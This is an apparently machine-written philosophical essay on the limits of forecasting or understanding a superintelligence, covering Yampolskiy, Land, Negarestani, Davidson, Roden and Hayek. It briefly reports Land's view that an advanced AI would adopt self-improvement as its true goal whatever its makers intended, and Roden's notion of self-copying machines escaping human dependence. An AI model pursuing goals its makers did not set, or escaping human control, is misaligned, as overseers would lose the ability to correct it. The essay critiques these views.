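# Can a superintelligence be predicted or understood before it exists? Self-reference and the limits of forecasting AI

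## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach human-level AI within about a decade. What might follow has therefore become a practical question. Some writers doubt that anyone can answer it beforehand. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that science-fiction authors who tried to extrapolate technology met an "opaque wall across the future". The philosopher Nick Land claimed in 2014 that only a superintelligence could grasp itself.

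To write down a superintelligence's reactor design in advance, a person would have to design the reactor themselves, which by assumption only the superintelligence can do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which quotes Vinge's remark, turns this difficulty into a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

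The proof depends mostly on the step from predicting decisions to being able to make them, and on how many decisions the person must predict correctly. Yampolskiy claims only that a superintelligence's specific actions can't be predicted "precisely and consistently", and allows that statistical guesses may still beat chance.

### Superintelligence, prediction and explanation

The definition above is close to Bostrom's (1998) in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes an intellect that far outclasses the most gifted people in almost every field, including wisdom, social skill and scientific originality. Bostrom's definition leaves open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are very bad at others, such as holding a conversation in real time. Genewein and colleagues use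 a different threshold, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people.

Whether a superintelligence is compared with individuals or with groups matters for Yampolskiy's proof, which compares it with individuals. If a thousand specialists working together could predict a system that none of them could match alone, the contradiction would not arise, but it would arise for a system that outclassed the whole group.

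The philosopher David Chalmers, cited in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), considers a wider gap, with a machine at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad also reports doubts about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent notion. If it isn't, "as smart as" has no single meaning, and we have to compare machines with humans task by task.

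In this report, a prediction is a statement made beforehand about what a system will do or what will result. It may include a probability, as in "a 70 per cent chance of rain". An explanation is an account of why a system does what it does, and it may come after the event.

Philosophers disagree about how closely explanation is tied to prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means showing that it should have been expected, given the laws and the circumstances. Anyone who can explain an event could therefore have predicted it from the same information, at least with high probability. Wesley Salmon disagreed. Suppose half of all patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly, but only one in ten do so if they have a resistant strain and go untreated. If one of these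 untreated patients recovers quickly, then for Salmon, a full statement of the relevant factors and their probabilities explains the recovery, even though it was unlikely.

It is also possible to predict something without being able to explain it. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. So a forecaster might correctly predict what a superintelligence will do without understanding it, and, if Salmon is right, might come to understand it after failing to foresee what it did. Someone who agrees with Hempel will find the second possibility much harder to accept.

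### What one might want to predict

A tenant has locked herself out of her flat and phones a locksmith. She has no idea which tools he will use or in what order, so his exact actions are beyond her. She is nevertheless confident of the outcome: the door will be open. If the firm publishes its records, she also knows how long such jobs take on average, though hers may be the awkward one. When he will turn up is anyone's guess, and the guess has little to do with locks, since it depends on traffic and on his other customers. And she can rule some things out from physics alone. He will not cross the city in ten seconds. (Afterwards he may show her the broken spring, and she will understand a repair she could not have foretold.)

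All of these have counterparts for a superintelligence. Its exact actions would be the designs, moves or sentences it produces. Yampolskiy's proof is about these actions, and so is Vinge's principle, the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, though one may be able to predict that it will reach its goals.

Predicting the outcome requires knowing the goal. The tenant can predict that the locksmith will open the door because the tenant knows that is what locksmiths do. But as Yampolskiy notes, the makers of an AI system may know its goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better". They could then be confident that the system will succeed and still have little idea what the world will look like afterwards.

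Average behaviour is often easier to predict than a single act, but estimating an average requires a record of past behaviour. The first system of its kind has no such record, so a forecaster has to use records of weaker systems and hope that they still apply.

When a superintelligence arrives depends on money, chips and research, so someone could predict the date correctly while knowing nothing about what it would think. In 1997 Bostrom made a forecast for hardware alone, treating software as a separate problem. He estimated the computing power of the human brain at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, took the fastest supercomputer of the day, at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. The lower estimate gave a date between 2004 and 2008, and the upper one gave a date between about 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold uncertainty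 about the brain's computing power therefore changed the forecast by less than two decades.

Physics sets upper limits that hold for any mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude possible futures even when nobody can say which of the remaining ones will happen. In Bostrom's example, a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information, and a civilisation spreading through space no faster than light gains volume only as the cube of time. Exponential growth in computing power must therefore stop eventually, barring new physics. Bostrom adds that such feasibility studies do not show when something will happen.

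### Three arguments against forecasting a superintelligence

According to the capability-gap argument, predicting or explaining a mind requires being at least as capable as that mind. Yampolskiy's proof applies this argument to prediction. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) applies it to explanation, arguing that to understand a stronger system's move, people would have to break it into steps that each fit into a human mind. For some moves, no such steps may exist, even though people can easily check that the move worked.

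The embedding argument is that a predictor inside the world it predicts cannot be right about everything in that world, including itself, because its predictions are events that affect that world. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish "external" predictability, by an observer outside the universe, from "embedded" predictability, by an observer inside it. They argue that a fully deterministic universe guarantees only external predictability.

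According to the new-knowledge argument, nobody can state today a discovery that will only be made later, because stating it would mean making it now. Nobody can therefore predict anything that depends on the content of future discoveries. A superintelligence might both result from such discoveries and make many of its own.

These arguments are easy to confuse because each describes someone who cannot predict what will happen, but they differ in what would remove the obstacle. A more intelligent forecaster would close a capability gap. More intelligence would not solve the embedding problem, but moving the forecaster outside the system would, as would preventing the forecast from affecting events. If the prediction depends on knowledge nobody has yet discovered, the forecaster can only wait for the discovery or make it.

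### The red-or-green machine

A simple box with a red light and a green light can illustrate the embedding argument. The box accepts a forecast of which light it will show next, then shows the other one. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) calls such a box a counterpredictive machine and points out how ordinary it is. Any programmer could write one in a few lines, and nothing in it is random.

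Rummens and Cuypers express the problem in symbols. Let P be the forecast and A the machine's action, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P = A. But once the machine has received the forecast, it does the opposite, so A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution, even though they grant the forecaster unlimited memory and computing power and perfectly precise measurements. Some earlier philosophers had thought that a fast enough forecaster might succeed by revising its answer at the last moment. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by setting a deadline for the forecast a definite time before the light comes on.

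This is a case of self-reference because the forecast is about a chain of events that includes the forecast. Ismael describes a regress in which the forecaster, to get the light right, must first predict its own prediction, then update on that, then predict the update. The forecast fails because self-reference is combined with the reversal. If the box were rewired to show whichever colour it receives, the self-reference would remain but every forecast would come true.

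A forecaster can still be right every time if it keeps its real answer secret and gives the machine something else to read. So can a bystander who sees which forecast the machine was given. Even a forecaster that always tells the machine "red" when it finds no consistent answer can work out that the green light will come on, but it would be wrong if it gave the machine that answer instead. The capability-gap argument doesn't apply here, because the machine is so simple that a child could explain its behavior.

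A diagonal argument applies the same reversal to any proposed universal predictor. Suppose a program F can predict, within a known time, which light any machine will show first, given that machine's blueprint.

1. Build a machine M that contains a copy of F and a copy of M's own blueprint. (A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can have access to its own description in this way.)
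2. M runs F on the blueprint and waits for the answer.
3. M shows the other colour.

F is wrong about M, and since F could have been any program of this sort, no such program is right about every machine. Some other program G may predict M correctly, but then there is another machine that G gets wrong. Keeping F's forecast in a sealed envelope no longer helps either, because M computes the forecast itself.

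The name goes back to Georg Cantor, who in 1891 took a list of infinite sequences and built a new one by changing the first entry of the first sequence, the second entry of the second, and so on down the diagonal. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list. Kurt Gödel used a related method in 1931 to show that mathematics has unprovable truths, and Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that Turing's proof has the same structure as the story of the two lights.

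*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment in which a prediction is used to make itself false. A controller runs the predictor on a description of the current experiment to get a forecast of which of two detectors will click. It then adjusts the optics so that a single photon reaches the other detector. According to the paper, quantum randomness plays no part in this, and engineers can avoid the problem by designing the equipment so that a forecast about the current run cannot reach any control that affects that run. This sacrifices some flexibility, since the controller can no longer act on such forecasts.

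Philosophers dispute what the box proves beyond its own case. Ismael draws lessons from it about determinism, and Dorst about what laws of nature are. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks both subjects are irrelevant and that the box shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. None of them thinks that a forecast fed into a working box could be correct.

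### Ordinary limits

Chaos, which makes small errors grow exponentially, is one reason forecasts fail even when no minds are involved. If an initial error e grows to e × 2<sup>t</sup> after t days, measuring ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by a little over three days, and another tenfold improvement adds only the same again. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a meteorologist. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the practical horizon for weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the place are more accurate. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its particular course is not, although in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably.

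Missing data can limit a forecast, and so can too little computing power. A person who knows every digit of a very large number may still not know its factors, because finding them would take too long. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty.

None of these explains the red-or-green machine. Dorst observes that one could build the box so sturdily that small measurement errors wouldn't matter, and run it well within the period when everything else about it is predictable. The revealed forecast would still fail. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) also treats chaos and the limits of formal proof as two distinct horizons, but argues that because they interact, an agent cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict.

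In practice, these obstacles occur together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) lists three for anyone trying to predict how people and other agents will respond to a powerful AI system. Nobody can observe beforehand how they will behave once they know such a system is operating among them. They may react to the predictions themselves, which is the embedding problem. And the number of possible interactions grows too large for the available computing power, a problem weather forecasters also face. The hardest distinction to draw is between a shortage of computing power and a capability gap. Someone with a superintelligent program's code, its inputs and unlimited time could in principle work through it step by step and write down what it will do. The capability-gap argument depends partly on whether this counts as predicting the superintelligence or only as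 running it slowly.

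## Nick Land's claim that only a superintelligence could grasp itself

Nick Land is a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later wrote attacks on democracy that parts of the far right have taken up. He makes his claim about superintelligence at the end of "Teleoplexy: Notes on Acceleration", an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#* (2014). The anthology is about accelerationism, a family of views on which radicals should speed up capitalism's upheavals instead of resisting them. Land mostly uses the word for a theory of why capitalism speeds up.

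The essay consists of twenty-one numbered notes and uses many coined words. In the last note, Land concludes that the "theoretical apprehension of teleoplexic hyperintelligence cannot be accomplished by anything other than itself", meaning that only a superintelligence can understand a superintelligence. This goes further than Yampolskiy's proof, which was about prediction. Land's claim is about theory, so it also covers explanation, including explanation after the event.

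### How Land gets there

Land starts from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that production becomes more effective as it becomes more roundabout. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to make a net eats less that week but catches more afterwards. The net is both a form of saving and a technology, and Land thinks the two are barely distinct under capitalism. A bigger catch pays for better nets, which bring in a bigger catch. Any loop driven by its own output will speed up unless something restrains it. Central banks and regulators provide some of that restraint, and Land makes a "firm prediction" that the usual practical problem of modern civilisation will be how to control an explosion.

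Critics of modernity have long complained that it turns means into ends, so that we build machines to build more machines. Land agrees that this happens but doesn't object to it. He coins the word "teleoplexy" for this twisting of purposes, says that it comes in degrees, as temperature does, and calls it "indistinguishable from intelligence". He associates teleoplexy with complexity, efficiency and operational capability, and says that markets select for it, but he gives no argument for equating it with intelligence.

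If this intelligence is a quantity, it should be measurable, but Land sees three difficulties with using prices, the obvious measure. One is that prices are relative. A machine may cost more this year because it has become scarcer or because there is more money in circulation, so it is very hard to derive an absolute measure of productive power from prices. Another is that asset prices depend on expectations about the future. A company with no product can be worth billions because investors see some chance of profits in ten years, and their estimates affect where money goes today. (Land has long been interested in ideas that make themselves real.) Much of what the theorist wants to describe therefore doesn't yet exist.

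The remaining difficulty is that the theory is part of what it describes. An analyst who published a correct valuation of the whole economy would give traders something new to react to. Land also treats computerised finance as a process that is already estimating its own worth, which he puts as the question "How much is the world worth?", and he expects problems of self-reference to multiply as the calculations compound.

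Land then imagines that the estimate is correct. Markets would find the prices that send capital into automation, self-replication and self-improvement. This would cause an intelligence explosion, in which capability grows rapidly because AI systems improve AI systems. At that point the process would have an adequate theory of itself.

Land hedges more than his conclusion suggests. He says the three difficulties impede the investigation "formidably, although not invincibly". In the final note he adds that to approach the problem at all is to "partially anticipate" how the superintelligence will eventually understand itself. He also doesn't treat its arrival as certain, since a state or a company might abort it, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI".

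### The argument step by step

Land never sets out his reasoning as premises, and an admirer might object to anyone doing it for him. But the conclusion is a definite claim, and it seems to need something like the following:

1. Under capitalism, economic growth and technical progress are one self-reinforcing process.
2. This process is a form of intelligence, and unless something stops it, it will become a superintelligence.
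3. Any theory of the process is itself part of the process.
4. Understanding the process is as hard as the process is complex.
5. Nothing else will be capable enough to match that complexity.
6. Therefore nothing but the superintelligence can understand the superintelligence.

Land treats capital and technology as one process, and they clearly do feed each other. Whether that feedback runs away or levels off is a question for growth models, and Land himself says that only very unusual explosions last. The larger problem is that Land is describing the whole of industrial capitalism, whereas a superintelligence in the ordinary sense is a system that some laboratory might train in a few data centres, and would be the latest product of that process. We could understand such a system without fully understanding industrial capitalism, just as a zoologist can know a great deal about finches without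 a complete theory of evolution.

**The theory as part of its object.** People often understand things they belong to. Demographers appear in their own censuses, and linguists write grammars of English in English. This becomes a problem when the theory changes what it describes, as the forecast does in the case of the red-or-green machine, though even that machine is easy to explain. A historian who explains the crash of 1929 doesn't change the crash. So this premise is a problem for predictions that traders or politicians will hear about and act on, but much less of a problem for explanations.

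Self-reference also fails to support Land's claim that a superintelligence could grasp itself while we can't. A superintelligence is more entangled with itself than anything else is, so if self-reference rules out a complete theory of a superintelligence, it rules out the superintelligence's own theory before ours.

The words "anything other than itself" raise a further problem. If human theorists are part of the process, then the process produces their theories, and Land's conclusion may well be true but excludes nobody. Land partly accepts this, since he says that the process has no choice but to fund its own investigation and that accelerationism exists only because it has been given that task. To exclude people, he has to place them outside the process, and then their theories are no longer part of it.

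Land's claim therefore depends mostly on a capability-gap argument. He equates the difficulty of understanding a superintelligence with its intensity, but gives no reason for doing so. The equation would be plausible if understanding something meant listing everything in it, since a full record of a process is about as large as the process. But theories are usually much smaller than what they describe. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas containing perhaps 10<sup>23</sup> molecules without specifying where any of them is. A theory of a superintelligence might be partial in the same way and still be useful. Land needs an argument like Friedrich Hayek's for a limit on what one mind can explain about another.

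The defensible part of Land's claim is that a less capable mind can't follow a superintelligence in every detail. Few people would deny this, and it is compatible with the partial anticipation that Land allows.

### Could anyone test it?

Land writes that accelerationists must track events, "whether to confirm or disconfirm" the singularity he expects. But he also explains at length why the evidence might not show up. In his account, ownership laws obscure how far capital already runs itself, and official statistics miss productive equipment that people buy as household goods, such as 3D printers. Corporations and intelligence agencies may also hide the singularity's approach and alter its course. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but together they would let a believer explain away almost any decade without signs of the singularity, especially since Land's essay contains no dates and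 no unit for measuring teleoplexy.

The claim about understanding is stronger, though it can't be tested directly until a superintelligence exists. A superintelligence could then explain many of its decisions to one group of people, who would try to predict its decisions in new cases alongside a second group who had heard no explanations. If the first group did no better after years of trying, Land would have some evidence for his claim. If they did much better, he would have to say that he had meant complete understanding, which the superintelligence might not have of itself either. The experiment would need a standard for understanding set in advance, and Land doesn't give one in the essay.

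### Negarestani's objection

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, a former ally of Land, has made the most sustained attack on the premise that the process is a form of intelligence. He wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence, then turned to a rationalism built on Hegel and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. His *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) never mentions Land, but Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, takes Land to be the book's main target and counts ten objections to him in it.

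The book centres on a thought experiment about a robot called Kanzi. At first Kanzi only senses things, such as a fuzzy grey item (in fact a monkey) that moves behind a black shape and makes a noise. Kanzi can track the item and react to it, but cannot be mistaken about it, because Kanzi has no notion of how things are apart from how they seem. Then it meets two other robots that can already talk, and their reports sometimes contradict its impressions. By learning to match their sounds to the scene, Kanzi comes to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Later it learns to combine signs and draw inferences from them. If Kanzi calls a thing red, it is committed to calling that thing coloured and may not call it green. The other robots can challenge what Kanzi asserts, and Kanzi can revise its view. Negarestani holds that general intelligence consists in such abilities, which require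 a shared language and other speakers.

From this he draws what Moynihan (2019), in *The Child is the Parent of the Geist*, calls the book's core axiom, a "necessary link between intelligence and the intelligible". Moynihan explains this link in terms of rules. You can't work out what people ought to have said from a list of what they did say, however long it is. A mind that can judge correctly must also be able to judge wrongly, which requires a standard other than what actually happens.

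Negarestani applied this to Land by name in a lecture that Triple Ampersand published as *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). Land describes teleoplexy as a scale of "absolute but obscure improvement". Negarestani replies that if the improvement is obscure in principle, nobody can defend calling it improvement. Market success doesn't establish improvement either, because prices also reflect scarcity, unequal information and coercion. He also borrows a distinction from the philosophy of biology between being selected and being selected *for* something. A company may outlast its rivals because it is intelligent, holds a patent or has a friend who is a minister, and its survival alone doesn't show which of these was the reason.

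Much of Negarestani's lecture is abuse, as he warns at the start, and much of it concerns Land's prose and politics. The relevant claim is that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence." He wants anything that claims authority over people to remain open to their questions and corrections, but he says he isn't demanding transparency in advance.

That qualification limits the force of the objection to Land. The objection shows that anyone who calls a system superintelligent already knows which tasks it performs and what counts as performing them well. But they can know this without knowing how the system does it, just as the tenant can see that her door is open without understanding how the locksmith opened it. Negarestani has a good case against the idea of an intelligence we could understand nothing about, but he hasn't shown that we could understand its methods.

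### Le's defence of Land

Le thinks Land can answer all ten objections. He draws on *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that Land began publishing in draft on his blog in 2018, rather than on "Teleoplexy", so he defends Land's wider outlook more than the argument set out above.

Digital coins are easy to copy, so Bitcoin had to stop cheats from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts themselves. In Bitcoin, many computers share one record of every payment, and some of them compete to add the next batch by solving mathematical puzzles that require heavy computation. The network rejects a coin that someone has already spent, and no official has to deliberate. Le concludes that this system separates the real from the fake without any exchange of reasons. Conversation would then be only one form of intelligence, and perhaps an inferior one, given how often people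 argue themselves into mistakes.

Bitcoin is a strange example, though, because people wrote its rules and anyone can read them. A payment is "real" in the relevant sense if it complies with those rules, and the network checks nothing else. If Bitcoin is intelligent, programmers understand that intelligence very well.

Le's other example, connectionism, works better. In this approach, complex behaviour arises from many simple linked units without anybody programming in the rules. The strongest AI systems since he wrote have been neural networks, which belong to that tradition, and their makers can't state the rules the systems follow. But the systems learned from a huge amount of human writing, and people can question them in ordinary language, which is more or less what Negarestani would have hoped for.

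Le also defends Land's view of what a superintelligence would want. You need intelligence to reach any goal, and Land infers from this that intelligence is what every goal-seeker really wants. He concludes that an advanced AI would come to treat self-improvement as its true purpose, whatever purpose its makers had given it. In the lecture, Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. This seems right, because needing something as a means gives you a reason to get enough of it but not to give up the goal it serves.

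But if Land is correct, we already know the main aim of every superintelligence before any exists. A forecaster who relies on Vinge's principle needs to know the agent's goal, and Land would have supplied it. He could reply that we know only the aim and can't know how the system will pursue it, but this is again the weaker claim.

Le closes by saying that demonstration has to settle the dispute and that "Only time will tell." That would require someone who can interpret the result.

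### Davidson on untranslatable thought

The American philosopher Donald Davidson's work bears on whether a superintelligence might think in concepts that we could never translate into ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues against a similar idea, that distant cultures, or scientists on either side of a revolution, may organise experience through wholly different "conceptual schemes". He thinks this idea becomes incoherent when one tries to state it clearly. He first ties schemes to languages, so that people whose languages translate into each other can share a scheme. A radically alien scheme would then be a language that is what he calls "largely true but not translatable".

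He doubts that we can separate the two halves of that phrase. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for any theory of truth for a language. For each sentence of the language, the theory must yield a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the sentence quoted on the left. Davidson thinks that without translation we have no idea what it would mean to call the foreign sentences true, and so no idea what an alien but accurate scheme would be.

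One might try to reach, by stages, a conceptual scheme that we can't translate. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we had understood her. The same chain could be made of AI systems, each reporting on a more advanced successor. If the last system we could talk to told us that its successor was having thoughts we couldn't follow, Davidson would ask why we had translated the word it used as "thoughts".

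Davidson thinks partial failures of translation do make sense. Suppose your friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its small rear mast in a different place. He may have seen badly, or he may use the word differently from you. You decide which by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson holds that all interpretation works like this. To understand others at all, "we must count them right in most matters".

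This rules out the version of Land's position in which someone could have good evidence that a thing thinks and still find every one of its thoughts opaque. Davidson's method looks hard to apply to Land's example, the market, because it starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and a market has prices rather than sentences. Land would need some other reason to believe that the market thinks.

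The capability gap remains. Translation could fail only in part, but in exactly the part we most wanted to understand. We could also translate something without being able to follow it. If someone put a ten-million-line proof into English line by line, no reader would learn from it why the theorem was true. Philosophers also dispute Davidson's reasoning itself. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses material from his own work to construct counterexamples, and contends that he equivocates in moving from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes". Even if Davidson is right, his interpreter has the speaker in front of her, so he gives us no way to work out what a superintelligence will believe before it exists.

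### Roden on learning by making

The British philosopher David Roden thinks we may well come to understand our successors, but only once they exist. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, begins with a network he calls the Wide Human, which includes people and everything that both depends on them and keeps their societies going, such as cities, languages, domestic animals and toothbrushes. A posthuman is a descendant of this network, born or manufactured, that technical change has enabled to live and act outside it. The descendants of such a being are also posthumans.

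The definition doesn't require high intelligence. A brilliant program that people must power and repair is still inside the network. A machine of modest abilities would be outside it if it had gone wild and could copy itself without human help, although Roden thinks anything less capable than a human is unlikely to manage this.

He gives two main reasons why nobody can predict what posthumans would be like. First, very different technologies might produce them, and we can't be sure that a given technology is feasible until someone builds a working prototype. Second, he expects their important features to be emergent in the strong sense that nobody could infer them from the starting conditions, and the only way to discover them would be to let the process run. He compares this to George Boole and Gottlob Frege's nineteenth-century work on formal logic, which later shaped programming languages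 and whose effect on the world no forecaster of the time could have guessed. This is close to the new-knowledge argument.

Emergence of this kind surprises people only once, because after watching one disconnection they can predict others with the same causes. Roden also rejects the idea that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), he had described a position on which they might be "unintelligible in human terms". By 2013 he held that this would require a human essence that included a fixed limit on what humans can understand, and he doesn't believe in human essences. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens able to think both in sentences and in whatever replaced sentences.

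The point about essences is weaker than it looks. Dogs can't learn calculus, and limits of memory, attention and lifespan are enough to explain this without a theory of canine essence. Roden more or less grants this when he allows that posthuman thought might be incomprehensible to anyone whose own mind had not been altered to match.

He concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because we have a duty to evaluate what our technology may bring about and can't evaluate posthumans until some exist. Years later he still wrote that we have no access to the posthuman "doll space" "prior to making it" (quoted in Konior and Roden 2020, *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*). He also considers the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something dangerous. In its strictest form, he says, it would forbid nearly every decision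 about technology, including the decision to give one up. A milder form requires reasonable evidence of harm before anyone intervenes, and that evidence won't exist until a disconnection is close.

All this assumes that someone will be left to do the evaluating. Roden admits that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, and if the first one were, the knowledge would come too late to be of use. His own account suggests that builders could more carefully stop at a working precursor and study it, because he says the potential for disconnection may become visible at that stage, before disconnection happens. They would learn some of what Roden wants to know, though not what the finished system would be like.

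## Hayek's argument that a mind cannot explain a mind as complex as itself

Land gives no reason why explaining a mind should require a more capable one. The economist Friedrich Hayek tries to give one in *The Sensory Order* (1952), which presents a theory of the mind he first drafted as a student in Vienna. He concludes in the last chapter that a mind can fully explain only things less complex than itself. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, quotes an old quip to the same effect, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it.

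### Explaining as sorting

In Hayek's theory, to perceive something is to sort it. For example, a nerve impulse counts as red because of the other impulses it sets off, and those depend on what else is happening in the brain. Explaining an event is sorting on a larger scale, so any limit on sorting also limits explanation. The brain builds a model out of elements it can already sort, and the model shows how the result would change if one of those elements were different.

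Marsh sets out the argument in three steps:

1. The mind can explain only what its sorting apparatus allows.
2. A sorting apparatus cannot explain anything more complex than itself.
3. Therefore the mind cannot fully explain itself.

As stated, this doesn't follow, because a mind is not more complex than itself. The second step has to be stronger, as it is in Hayek's own wording. He says the apparatus must be *more* complex than whatever it sorts, so equal complexity is not enough. He gives the example of a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond differently to many lengths.

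Hayek says a more complex brain might explain ours but could not explain its own workings, "and so on". By the same argument, people could not explain a superintelligence, but it could not fully explain itself either, which contradicts half of Land's claim. Only something even more complex could fully explain it.

### Ten properties and ten detectors

Hayek offers a stricter proof based on counting. Suppose objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are heavy or magnetic. Each object falls under ten headings, so he would give it a complexity of 10. A machine that responds differently to every combination of properties must distinguish 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 classes, so he would give it a complexity of 1,024. With twenty properties, the machine's complexity would be over a million.

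But ten detectors are enough to build this machine. Each detector tests for one property and lights a lamp if the object has it, so the ten lamps show a different pattern for each of the 1,024 combinations. Hayek gets his large gap by counting properties for the object and combinations for the machine. If we use the same measure for both, we get either ten properties and ten detectors, or 1,024 possible objects and 1,024 possible responses. By either measure, the machine sorts every object correctly while being only as complex as the object.

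His other example has the same weakness. An adding machine can display numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that figure, nearly as many that add up to the figure below it, and so on down, so the machine can perform more additions than the largest number it can display. But the total is easy to calculate. For pairs of different numbers it is exactly 250,000,000,000,000,000, which would fit on two such displays side by side. A short description can cover everything a machine can do, even when the number of those things is enormous.

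Hayek's argument about building models is better than his argument about sorting. A model has to show what each element would do in other situations as well as the actual one. A box might have ten switches that change once a second according to some rule. A complete table of the rule would list the next position of all ten switches for each of the 1,024 possible positions, which takes 10,240 yes-or-no entries, so the model would be very large even though the box is small. But the box carries out the rule with wires and doesn't contain the table. If each switch responds only to its two neighbours, ten tables with four entries each describe everything the box will do. A rule that nobody could shorten would need an amount of wiring comparable to the full table, and the box would no longer be small.

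An apparatus that could model *every* possible ten-switch box would need more capacity than any one of those boxes, but a person who wants to understand one particular mind doesn't need to be able to model all possible minds. The explainer still needs enough room for a description of the thing explained. This is a constraint on any explainer, and a severe one for a brain, but it doesn't rule out explaining an equally complex mind.

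### Programs that contain their own description

Hayek also argues that a mind's picture of the world, to be complete, would have to include the picture itself, then the picture within that picture, and so on in an infinite regress. He calls the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction".

Kleene's recursion theorem, which supplied the red-or-green machine with its own blueprint, shows that complete self-description involves no contradiction. Take any mechanical procedure *f* that works on the text of a program together with some further input *x*. Kleene proved in 1938 that there is always a program *e* for which

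*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

In other words, *e* behaves as if somebody had handed it a copy of its own text and told it to apply *f*. If *f* simply prints the text it receives, then *e* is a program that prints itself. Programmers write such programs for fun, and there is one in English:

Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

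Anyone who follows this instruction will reproduce all of it, including the quotation marks. It contains one piece of text and uses it twice, first as an order and then as material to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of itself with a still smaller copy inside. Cells use DNA in a similar way, both as instructions for building proteins and as a string to duplicate.

So a finite thing can contain a complete description of itself, and the regress argument fails. But the theorem doesn't show that the thing understands the description, and a program that prints its own code understands nothing. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, uses a stricter test from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that we don't really understand something until we can teach it to a computer as an algorithm. Charlesworth adds that people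 who write a program that then teaches itself from data have not passed this test. This applies to the makers of today's neural networks. They have a record of every number in the network and could let the network read it, but that alone wouldn't tell them or the network why it gives the answers it does.

Kleene's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, and it applies to a program's text, not its state while running. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections and could not memorise a list of them all. A computer with a full memory also could not keep a complete record of that memory in one part of it and use the rest for other work. These are limits of storage, and notebooks or disks outside the system relieve them.

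### What Charlesworth proved

According to Marsh, Hayek came to see his limit on what a mind can explain as a generalised case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove, but its proof works only if arithmetic can describe its own proofs. This makes the comparison awkward, because Hayek's argument is supposed to show that such self-description is impossible.

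Gödel's theorem is also hard to apply to people because it is about consistent systems that follow formal rules. In a standard system, one contradiction is enough to prove everything, including 0 = 1. People contradict themselves all the time without coming to believe everything. Charlesworth mentions experiments on estimating magnitudes in which a third of the participants were off by roughly 30,000 per cent. He therefore looks for a theorem that allows for mistakes. His "agent" is just a list of questions with the answers it would give, right or wrong, and he asks it whether particular computer programs will ever stop.

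He proves that for every agent, either no computer program can reproduce the agent's answers, or there is a program about which the agent cannot give the right answer, or both. If a program can reproduce the agent's answers, a mechanical procedure can construct from it the question that the agent cannot answer correctly.

The reason is the reversal we met in the red-or-green machine. Suppose some software answers exactly as Anna would. We write a program D that asks the software, "Will D ever stop?" If the reply is yes, D runs for ever. If the reply is no, D stops. Anna's answer is the same as the software's, so it is wrong. (If she never answers, D waits for ever, and she has failed to say so.)

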